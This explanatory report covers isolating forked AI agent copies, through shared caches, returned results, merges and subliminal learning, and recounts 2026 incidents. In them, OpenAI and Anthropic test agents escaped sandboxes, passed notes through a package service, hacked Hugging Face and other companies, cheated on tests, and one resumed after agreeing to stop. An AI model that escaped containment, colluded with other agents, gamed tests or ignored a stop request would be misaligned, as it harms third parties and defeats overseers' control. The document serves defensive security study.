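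Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed that other requests in the same batch can change a model's answer. They searched for requests that would interfere with the prompt "1+1=", and changed Mixtral's most likely answer from 2 to 1. Mixtral normally has no limit on how many tokens each expert can process, and the attack failed until they added a limit of 38 tokens per expert in a batch of 96. It also failed when the limit was half the batch or more, and when the target request came first in the batch.

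This is evidence that interference is possible, but not that it is common, because the researchers controlled all seven neighbouring requests and the model gave the correct answer a probability of only 26% to begin with. But developers have reasons to use such limits. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes them to speed up models, and notes that they change nothing for an expert whose load stays below the limit. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) uses the same mechanism to learn what a neighbouring request contains. A firm with its own server can check whether its model has a limit and remove it.

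### Shared prompt caches

An agent resends its conversation record with each request, so most of each prompt repeats the one before. Model servers save the intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. This reuse makes the first token of the reply arrive sooner. *InputSnatch* (2024) reports that the time saved grows with the length of the reused text. *CacheProbe* (2026) explains how an outsider can use this timing difference to work out what someone else's prompt contained. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found caches shared between customers at seven providers, including OpenAI.

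A forked copy has the same record as the original up to the fork. If the two share a cache, the copy's requests may keep that part of the record in the cache while the original is idle, so the original's next reply arrives sooner. This would rarely change what the original does.

Reusing cached parts of a prompt can also change the text, because it affects how the server groups its sums. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a server that adds in blocks of 32 and has 80 items in the cache and 48 new ones. The server needs five blocks if it handles the cached and new items separately, but only four if it handles them together. Detent returned the same results in all of its tests where only the reused share of the prompt changed.

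A *semantic cache* is a greater danger to the original. It stores finished answers and returns them for later questions with a similar meaning. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) treats these caches as a second source of timing leaks. If the original and its copy share one, the copy might mark invoice 42 as paid in its duplicate ledger and then ask whether that ledger shows it as paid. When the original asks about the live ledger in similar words, the cache may return the answer it stored for the copy. This is a storage channel in Lampson's terms. The firm should turn the cache off or give each agent its own.

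### When the copy needs separate hardware

For the firm, the importance of each shared part depends on whether it can change a payment.

| Shared part | What the copy can change | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time, disk, memory bandwidth | Seconds of delay, failed commands | Integrity |
| Processor caches | Microseconds of delay | Secrecy, unless the secret is a live key |
| Batch on the model server | Wording, and occasionally a decision | Integrity |
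| Experts with a limit | The answer itself | Both |
| Cache of prompt beginnings | Speed of a reply, rarely its wording | Secrecy |
| Semantic cache | The answer itself | Both |

Separate hardware is often unnecessary. If the firm only needs the same payments to go out on the same day, it can reserve processor time and memory for the original and lengthen its timeouts to, say, five minutes, so that a 33-second query is harmless. The firm can also have the original check with the bank whether a payment went through before trying again.

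A copy that may be hostile should have its own machine if the original's machine holds live keys, because time protection on ordinary processors is incomplete. Any copy also needs its own machine if its trial loads memory heavily and the original has tight deadlines, since the memory bus is hard to divide.

A separate model server is worth paying for when even a rare change in a decision would be serious and the shared server has no reliable deterministic mode. If the copy uses an outside provider, it also needs its own account, because two agents on different servers can still use up a shared request quota.

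## Bringing results back from the copy

If the trial with the ledger's new columns succeeds, the engineer makes the same change to the live ledger, so the original's behaviour depends on what happened in the copy. This violates noninterference, so the fifth condition needs a weaker definition, under which the copy may affect the original only through the result it returns.

### Same result, same behaviour

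Let R stand for everything the copy returns, including the time at which each part arrives. Now compare two runs that start from the same fork and differ only in what the copy does. If R is the same in both runs, the original must behave the same in both. In the earlier notation, with α and β as the two sequences of actions, the condition is:

if purge(α) = purge(β) and R(α) = R(β), then output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, β), a)

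The first equation means that everyone except the copy takes the same actions in the same order. The condition must hold for every α, β and a. If the original acts partly at random, its replies must have the same probabilities in both runs.

Suppose the copy tests the payment script on 30 invoices in one run and 3,000 in the other, and returns "pass" at three o'clock both times. The condition then requires the original to make the same payments in both runs. If the larger test slows one of the original's queries past its timeout, and the original pays a supplier twice, the copy has violated the condition, because the second payment didn't result from the word "pass". A copy that returns nothing has the same R as an idle copy, so for that copy the condition is ordinary noninterference.

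The condition adapts an idea about secrets. Programs often have to reveal part of a secret, as when a salary database publishes an average. *Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, surveys the rules proposed for such releases. One of them, delimited release, applies to any two starting states that differ only in their secrets. If the released values are the same for both, the public results must also be the same. For integrity, the counterpart of such a release is an endorsement.

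Sabelfeld and Sands sort these rules by what a program releases, who releases it, where in the system and when. Delimited release covers only what is released. In their example, a program publishes the square of a secret number without using the command meant for releasing it, and delimited release accepts the program because releasing the square is allowed. Similarly, a copy could signal "pass" by filling a shared disk, and the condition on R would not rule this out. The definition Rushby adopted allows influence to pass only through a named go-between. It covers where the result comes out but not what it contains, so the firm needs both rules.

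The condition also becomes weaker as R grows. If the copy returns a complete log of its actions along with its "pass", any two runs with the same R contain the same actions by the copy, so the condition no longer forbids anything. The copy could slow the original's queries or use up its allowance without violating the condition. An engineer who wants a strong guarantee should therefore request as little as possible from the copy and keep the full log where the original can't read it.

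### Counting what a result can carry

If R has k possible values, it carries at most log₂ k bits, and the original can behave in at most k ways when everything else stays the same.

| What the copy returns | Possible values | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 |
| A choice among 8 scripts | 8 | 3 |
| An amount below one million euros, in cents | 100 million | 26.6 |
| A patch (a list of changes to a program) of 4 kilobytes | 2^32,768 | 32,768 |

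A choice among N scripts carries up to log₂ N bits. A 4-kilobyte patch contains 32,768 bits, so the number of possible patches of that size has 9,865 digits.

The time at which the copy returns its result can also carry information. If the copy can return "pass" or "fail" in any minute of an hour, there are 120 possible results instead of two, which is about 6.9 bits instead of one. The engineer can remove the extra bits by releasing every result at a fixed time.

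Information from repeated trials also adds up. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a rule that lets a shop record at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. An attacker who can choose which digits to ask for gets the whole number after a few purchases. A copy that returns one bit from each of 20 trials can choose among more than a million combinations. A limit on R should therefore cover all trials whose results reach the same original.

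### What a small result guarantees

A small R makes harm easier to find in advance. Suppose one-bit answers from the copy lead the original to make a wrong payment in 40% of runs. In each of those runs, at least one of the two possible answers leads to the wrong payment, so a random answer would cause it at least half the time. Random answers would therefore cause wrong payments in at least 20% of runs. More generally, if there are k possible answers and the copy's answers cause a harm with probability p, random answers would cause it with probability at least p/k.

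The engineer can use this to test the original without trusting the copy. With one bit, the engineer only has to check what the original does after "pass" and after "fail". With ten bits, a program can still check all 1,024 cases. With a patch, there are far too many cases to check, and p/k is so close to zero that the guarantee is useless.

But one bit can still cause serious harm. Suppose the engineer has written a script that pays foreign-currency invoices twice, and the copy tests it only on invoices in euros, the firm's own currency. The copy returns "pass", the engineer installs the script, and the firm pays twice. Returning fewer bits gives the copy fewer outcomes to choose from, but any of them can still be harmful, so both answers have to be safe before the engineer leaves the decision to the copy.

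The number of bits returned also depends on who wrote the options. Wang and Zheng supply a library with several ways of choosing among copies, such as best-of-N sampling or pairwise elimination. Picking one of eight attempts carries 3 bits, but that counts only the choice. If copies wrote the attempts, the original also receives a whole patch written by a copy.

Choosing the attempt with the best score can make a rare fault likely. Suppose 1% of attempts get a perfect score by exploiting a mistake in the test, and the others never get one. Among 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one exploits the mistake is about 63%, and in that case the engineer will commit a patch that exploits it. Better isolation would not prevent this, because the harmful patch comes back by the permitted route.

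### Merging changes with a live system

If the copy returns data, the engineer also has to combine them with whatever the original has changed since the fork. Liang and colleagues worked out rules for this in Alcatraz. They treat everything a sandboxed program did as one transaction, C, and everything that other programs did on the live system in the meantime as another, O. Their strictest rule requires that neither transaction wrote anything that the other read or wrote:

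- reads(C) ∩ writes(O) = ∅
- reads(O) ∩ writes(C) = ∅
- writes(C) ∩ writes(O) = ∅

They call this rule noninterference too, although it compares lists of files from two finished transactions and doesn't consider what else might have happened. It blocks some harmless commits. For example, if the original updates a price list at nine and the copy first reads it at ten, the copy has used the current prices, but the rule still blocks the commit.

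Databases usually apply a looser rule called *serializability*, which allows any result that the two transactions could have produced by running one after the other, in either order. Liang and colleagues found this rule too loose. Suppose the copy corrects a supplier's file while the original deletes it. If the copy's work counts as coming first, the rule treats the deletion as the correct outcome, even though the engineer has just read and approved the corrected version.

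Alcatraz therefore commits the copy's changes only if the result is the same as if the original had done all its work first and the copy had then done everything at the moment of the commit. To check this, Alcatraz requires that the copy first read each file after the last change to that file on the live system. The copy's writes need no such check, because no outside program could see them before the commit. Alcatraz also counts changing part of a file as a read, because the new version depends on the old one.

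A busy original will often change a file after the copy has read it. The engineer can then discard the copy's work, repeat the trial from the current state, or settle the conflict by hand. Liang and colleagues note that no system can guarantee an automatic commit unless it delays or stops programs outside the sandbox, which would defeat the sandbox's purpose. Even Alcatraz locks the files it replaces during a commit, so the original may have to wait briefly.

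BranchFS avoids conflicts by freezing the original and accepting only the first commit. Wang and Zheng cancel the remaining copies because those copies are now working from outdated files, and their changes could silently damage the result. The rule works well if any attempt that passes the tests is good enough. But the first copy to finish isn't necessarily the best, and on a crowded machine the order may depend on which copy got more processor time.

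### Two valid changes that break a rule

Suppose the firm allows at most 1,000 euros of payments to suppliers in any week, and the ledger's list of scheduled payments totals 300 euros at the fork. The original and the copy each check the total before adding a payment.

| | Total in the live ledger | Total in the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| At the fork | 300 | 300 |
| The original schedules 400 | 700 | 300 |
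| The copy schedules 500 | 700 | 800 |
| The engineer merges both lists | 1,200 | – |

Each change is valid on its own, but together they break the limit. The two agents added different entries, so a tool that looks only for entries changed by both finds no conflict. The merge isn't serializable, because whichever agent went second would have seen the first agent's payment and refused to add its own, so neither order leads to 1,200.

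Alcatraz's usual check would also catch the problem, because the copy read the list before the original changed it. But Liang and colleagues make an exception for system logs, since many programs add lines to them and a strict check would refuse nearly every commit. If both sides have only added lines to a log, Alcatraz keeps both sets, which is sensible because no log entry depends on the others. A program can't distinguish a list of payments from a log if both have only had lines added, but under the weekly limit, whether a payment is allowed depends on the total.

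The engineer can avoid this by committing an instruction instead of data. The copy returns "schedule 500 euros if the total stays within 1,000", and the live ledger checks that condition against its current total of 700 and rejects the instruction. Similarly, the engineer can make the column change by running the tested script on the live ledger, so that it also splits the entries made since the fork. The script may still encounter a kind of entry that wasn't in the trial, such as the firm's first invoice in Swiss francs, so the ledger should be able to cancel the whole change if any entry fails.

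When two copies have exchanged messages, one copy's result depends on the other's, so Liang and colleagues would commit both results or neither, although Alcatraz did not support this. A merge must also prevent an approval for a single payment from being used twice, since the original and the copy may both hold it.

### Files that run after they come back

Some returned files contain instructions that other programs will follow. Docker lists several kinds that run during ordinary work without anyone deliberately starting them, including build files, code editor settings, and Git hooks, which are scripts Git runs at set points, such as just before saving a version.

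Suppose the copy finishes on Monday, and its folder contains the new payment script and a changed settings file for the engineer's editor. When the engineer opens the folder on Tuesday, the editor runs a command from the settings file. The command runs outside the sandbox with the engineer's permissions, which include access to the live ledger. Every check on the copy's exits worked while it was running, but Condition B fails on Tuesday because what the editor does to the ledger depends on a file the copy wrote.

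*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a July report for the firm Pillar Security, found that agents in four coding tools could get out of their sandboxes. In almost every case, the agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load, scan or treat as safe.

Docker advises users to review changes before they run any modified code. It warns that Git's usual list of changes leaves out hooks, so users have to check those separately. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* tells developers to stop agents from writing to any configuration file, wherever it is. It also warns that people who have to approve many actions may start approving them without looking. An engineer will probably read a single payment script but not all of 400 changed files.

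A hostile copy could also interfere with the review. Liang and colleagues describe a program that changes a start-up file in the sandbox so that the user's viewing tool opens a false version of the results. To prevent this, they run the viewing tools outside the sandbox, with read-only access to the copy's files. But a trusted program then loads files from the copy. A more cautious engineer could open the files in a second sandbox with clean tools and no access to the ledger.

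It also helps to decide before the trial which files may come back. If the engineer wants only the payment script, a program can extract that file and delete everything else, including the editor's settings. The script still needs a careful review, because the original will run it every hour with access to the firm's money.

### Records that become training data

A copy can also influence later agents after the engineer has deleted it, because AI developers train new models on records of earlier models' work. This doesn't affect the original immediately, since its weights stay fixed while it runs. But if the provider trains the next version on the copy's records and the firm switches to that version, the copy will have influenced the agent that pays the invoices.

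If a copy earns a high score by cheating, reinforcement learning makes the next version more likely to cheat, as OpenAI found in its own training runs. A developer can look for cheating in the records and remove it. But training on records that contain nothing suspicious can also change a model, an effect called *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment and repeat it:

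1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A program removes every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. The researchers train a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student has the teacher's weights but never sees the instruction about the animal.
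5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

When the teacher's animal was the wolf, the share of a Qwen student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the best case with Qwen's standard instructions. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) used 30,000 lists for each animal and found the effect in Gemma and Llama models. Their Llama students named the teacher's animal almost every time.

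The teacher in these experiments resembles a forked copy, because it has the same weights as the student and differs only in its instructions. If each of the teacher's lists has ten numbers below 1,000, 30,000 lists can carry about 3 million bits, roughly 90 times as much as the 4-kilobyte patch.

### Why shared starting weights matter

A toy model has only two weights, u and v. When asked for a number, it answers u × v, and u is also how much it likes owls. Training changes both weights in the direction that improves the answer fastest.

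| Model | Weights (u, v) | Number it gives | Liking for owls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Teacher, after training to like owls more | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Student from the same start, after training to give the number 2 | (1.41, 1.41) | 2 | 1.41 |
| A different starting model | (−1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Student from that start, after training to give the number 2 | (−1.41, −1.41) | 2 | −1.41 |

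Both students learn to give the teacher's number from training data that doesn't mention owls. The first student's preference for owls grows, because from its starting weights the fastest way to raise the number also strengthens that preference. The second student starts out giving the same number but has different weights, and the same training weakens its preference for owls.

A similar argument applies to large models if the changes are small. Suppose the teacher's training changes its weights by Δ. On a given prompt, its output then changes by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each weight affects each output. A student with the same starting weights has the same J, and one step of training towards the teacher's output changes its weights in proportion to JᵀJΔ. To see whether this step agrees with the teacher's change, multiply the two together:

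Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

A square is never negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the product can be positive or negative.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits and has extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher on the digits, then trained a student to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learned to recognise digits far better than chance, but only if it had started from the teacher's initial weights. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar test with 16 sets of random extra outputs. In all 16, a student with the teacher's initial weights picked up more of the trait than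 a student from a different model. But when the students learned from the teacher's scores for ordinary words, both kinds of student picked up the trait.

### How far the effect extends

Different starting weights therefore reduce the risk but don't remove it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models on number lists from teacher models that preferred certain animals. As controls, they trained other students on lists from models with no such preference.

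| Student and teacher (Pythia models) | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

When the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from its number lists, sharing a model with the teacher gave no consistent advantage. Most of these experiments used models with 160 million weights, which are very small by current standards. Some of the strongest transfers between different models needed so much training that the student's general language ability suffered.

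Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, a low-compute training method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In their tests the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues found it when they trained all of a model's weights. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in only 12.9% when the researchers left out the standard instructions it had seen in training. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, the model in which Hadley and Gultepe found a very strong one. A developer therefore can't be sure that the effect will appear or that a particular training method will prevent it.

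A preference for wolves would not harm the firm, but more serious traits can pass between models too. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), the teacher cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. A student trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. Students trained on lists from teachers that had not been pushed towards cheating tried to cheat in at most 7.3%. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the numbers alone. A company that keeps only the text of a copy's work would probably pass on less of the copy's traits.

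The known defences all have gaps. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), most of the effect comes from the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens, and it mostly disappears if training skips them. But finding those positions requires comparing the teacher with others, which a developer who doesn't suspect a trait has no reason to do. Hadley and Gultepe note that shuffling the numbers or rewording the text destroyed the effect in earlier studies. However, when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models and 5% to 36% in the OLMo models.

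Leaving a copy's records out of training is safer, especially if the trial gave the copy unusual instructions or rewarded it for something the firm wouldn't want from the original. If the records go into training, they are part of R, however harmless they look. A firm that rents its model should therefore ask the provider whether it trains on customers' conversations and, if it does, exclude the copy's account from training.

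## How sandboxes failed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had broken into other companies' computers, and more disclosures followed in August and September. None of these agents was a copy forked from a working original, but the companies relied on their sandboxes for a similar purpose: to keep the agents' actions from affecting the companies' own research systems and the rest of the internet. In nearly every case, at least one of the five conditions was false, though the people running the test believed it was true.

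Most of the evidence comes from the companies. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the Harvard computer scientist James Mickens calls their explanations plausible but points out outsiders can't fully check them. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour in the OpenAI case and published their own report.

### Notes in a package service

Many of OpenAI's training and test tasks gave agents no internet access and no way to contact one another, but the agents still needed to install software. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company therefore let sandboxes use Artifactory, a package service that it ran on its own network and that could fetch packages from the internet. Many sandboxes shared a credential that let them write files to the service as well as read them.

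| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note, asking for a file it can't find |
| 13 May | Other agents find such notes and start adding their own |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to the message board but let the test continue |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents makes the service unavailable |
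| 5–8 July | OpenAI takes the service offline and rebuilds it, which erases the notes |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board in a different form |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert starts the investigation |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the break-in |

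The first note read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!", according to OpenAI's technical report. The agent did not have to hack anything to leave the note, because the shared credential already allowed it.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology) puts the number of agents involved in the hundreds. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports about 17,600 recovered agent actions. OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories in the package service that agents had used for messages. Each repository can hold any number of notes, so the number of messages could be much higher.

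Most of the agents on the July board were stuck on tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part in the discussion.

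The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package service and at Hugging Face, and used credentials left exposed online, to run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They went from access to one server to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Inside OpenAI, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and the company had to rebuild a research cluster along with its database and storage. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or products.

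The agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face. Many already had the secret value that the test asked for, but they had read online that the test also checks how an agent found it. They kept up the attack for days to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

### All five conditions at once

Each agent had its own container, which kept its ordinary files and processes separate, but the agents shared the package service. The notes were a storage channel in Lampson's sense, and the shared credential broke the third condition. During the rebuild, OpenAI stopped issuing that credential to new sandboxes and restricted the requests they could make. Agents still had a new board by 8 July, because the service continued to store something that one agent could set and another could see.

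The second condition failed because the service meant to control what left the sandbox was ordinary software with flaws of its own. The service had internet access, so an agent that took control of it had escaped the sandbox. The fourth condition failed on 4 July, when the agents' traffic alone brought the service down for everything else that used it.

One exchange between agents comes close to the standard definition of interference. An agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems paused because it reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on their shared board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. It gave the message as its reason in its recorded reasoning, though one log doesn't prove that the message caused it to continue. Other agents read the same board and refused to join in.

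The fifth condition failed through training. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate during training, even without a tool for it, and that this behaviour was "then reinforced". OpenAI believes the behaviour spread from tasks in which agents were allowed to cooperate. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

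Cheating increased too. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, and used a weakness in the test to copy the original. The high score it received reinforced the copying.

The model behind most of the July activity had trained while the first board was running. Erasing the notes could not undo what the model had already learned, and OpenAI thinks this learning probably made a second board a more obvious idea. The sandboxed runs had affected a later model through their training records, which no network control covers.

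### When the agent has been told that nothing is real

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and in September it added a fourth incident and published a fuller assessment. The four incidents involved seven runs. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours and had one agent working alone.

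A partner company, Irregular, had built all the tests. In each one, the model was given a fictional scenario and asked to break into a machine and retrieve a secret. According to its instructions, it was in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without bypassing any restrictions.

| Model | What it did |
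|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after trying and failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, reached several hundred rows of live data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
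| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

None of the affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the activity.

An agent's own caution is normally a second line of defence if the sandbox fails, and telling the agent that nothing is real removes that defence. Suppose a test's connection is open by mistake in 1% of runs. Suppose also that the agent would attack an outside company in 2% of runs if it thought the company was real, and in 50% if it thought the company was part of the exercise. Believing the company is part of the exercise then raises the chance of a real attack from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 200. Nobody sees the difference while the sandbox works, because attacks on simulated companies do no damage.

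An agent also can't easily correct this belief from what it observes. Test designers add realistic details, so a realistic target is weak evidence that the target is real. Mythos 5 took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as a sign of staging, and when real scanners began installing its package, it took them for scripted parts of the test. Early in the run, it had reasoned correctly that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay".

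In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had been misinformed. It withdrew much of that judgement in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the target was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. New instances of the model, shown single outputs from the run without the history, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic now describes two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness, and advises against inferring what a model believes from what it writes.

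The other models differed. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped, but in most reruns from earlier points it continued the attack.

Anthropic still holds that none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned. It also found no sign that the models tried to conceal anything or pursued a goal beyond the assigned task. That seems a fair reading. The harm could not have happened without the open connection, and the models' behaviour determined how much harm followed.

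A model's false belief that its environment is simulated can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

The engineer should therefore avoid telling the copy of the accounts agent that its payments aren't real. If the copied files accidentally include a live key, a copy that thinks its payments are fake will pay test invoices with real money. The instruction "Do not pay from the live account" is still useful if the isolation fails.

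### Other tests that reached real systems

Meta and Google had similar cases. CNN reported in August that one of Meta's models had entered a real company's systems (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents had also used an old German-language wiki as a message board in May. Some of their edits came from an account whose name imitated the administrator's. By autumn, OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about its models' activity, according to the blogger thezvi in *What Also Happened*.

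On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during testing. No barrier had failed, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and were relying on it to stay within its task. Agents in the institute's tests also invented human identities to deceive people.

### Would better sandboxes have been enough?

Some security engineers see nothing new in this. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks that an openly available model from 2025 could have made this kind of escape with the right tools. In his view, the incident is surprising only to people who assumed that OpenAI had better sandboxes.

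Keirstead, a security engineer interviewed by The Stack, said an agent that needs a package should ask an operator outside the sandbox, who puts the package where the agent can read but not change it. High-security tests also use a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. Keirstead added that proper monitoring would have raised an alarm at the moment of escape.

The first suggestion would have removed the message board, since agents could no longer write to the store. Making the old service read-only might not have stopped agents from communicating through it. A service that fetches packages on request changes its contents whenever an agent asks for something new, and another agent may be able to detect the change. Agents can communicate much less this way if a person decides what goes in. And because the store would have had no internet connection, an agent that took control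 of it could not have used it to get online.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the head of a company that sells developer tools, makes the related complaint that buyers can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one. It recommends rating enforcement on a scale from 0 to 4. A rule that the agent could ignore gets 1, and one that the operating system's kernel enforces irreversibly gets 3. The sentence in Anthropic's prompts about internet access would score 1 at best.

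Others doubt that boundaries can hold against capable agents. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits who tested whether GPT 5.6-Cyber could escape an ordinary virtual machine. It escaped so often that the engineer now considers standard virtual machines inadequate for such agents, because they contain too much code that an agent can attack, including code for harmless features such as a display. If the engineer is right, even the first condition depends on software that a strong agent can break.

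The cryptographer Matthew Green, who describes himself as mostly refereeing other people's arguments, gives support to both camps in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the package service in July without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks, a very ordinary kind of security failure.

But he also sees the two halves of a computer worm in the message board: a message that changes what an agent does, and an agent that passes the message on. In a passage that Willison reproduces, Green asks the reader to replace the package service with email, Slack or shared documents, and the test agents with people's personal assistants. Those assistants would have everything a worm needs, even if each ran in its own sandbox.

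This is a harder problem than a flawed package service, because an engineer can't remove the channel. The original accounts agent has to read letters from suppliers, and some of those suppliers will have their own agents. A sandbox can limit where the agent's replies go, but it can't detect whether a letter has changed the agent's plans. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, similarly distinguishes sandboxing, which determines whether an agent can reach a resource, from the separate control needed to determine what the agent may do there.

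Anthropic had run into the same limit in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. *How we contain Claude across products*, which Anthropic published in May, describes the fault. The sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs, and a planted file led Claude to upload a user's documents through that service to an attacker's account. The sandbox worked as designed, and Anthropic concluded that approving an address allows access to every function available there.

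The same account explains why Anthropic nevertheless puts the boundary first. Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission, so their approval was a weak check. An automatic reviewer catches about 83% of the actions in which Claude oversteps its task. That may be good enough for one mistake, but not for an agent that keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the reviewer, at least one of ten would succeed about 84% of the time. In one exercise, an employee pasted in a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out the requested credentials in 24 of 25 trials. Only a boundary that kept the credentials out of reach or blocked the traffic would have prevented this.

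Anthropic also found that the well-tested parts of its sandboxes held up, but a proxy it had written itself failed. OpenAI's weak point, at least for internet access, was also a supporting service.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but won't stay sufficient as agents improve unless companies keep investing in them. This middle position fits the evidence best, and a later escape supports its second half. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls, another of its models got out of a sandbox and reached a chatbot on the internet. Hindustan Times' *AI security needs to get much more robust* adds that the agent agreed to stop when a researcher objected, and then resumed.

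The two camps are partly talking about different agents. A working agent needs mail, payments and shared documents, so somebody has to judge what passes through them. A copy made for a trial can usually do without all three, so the engineers who want stricter separation have a much stronger case for copies.

### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI first removed the package service from its research sandboxes, blocked all outgoing traffic and moved every sandbox into a small virtual machine. Its longer-term plan assumes that agents will sometimes take control of a sandbox or a supporting service. Separate layers of protection should then keep one such failure from giving an agent access to the internet or other internal systems. This addresses the main weakness of the old design, in which the same service checked outgoing traffic and was connected to the internet.

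OpenAI now also requires a monitor that reads the model's reasoning during all training and tests with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had such monitors before July but didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that the monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule responds to what happened in May and June, when the tests continued after people saw the message board.

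OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It reports that its ordinary product instructions and software can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, but this figure comes from a test OpenAI designed after the incident.

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its new rules, which also apply to partners, require several:

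- The sandbox has no internet access by default and connects only to the model's own service, with the keys kept outside.
- Someone verifies this before every test.
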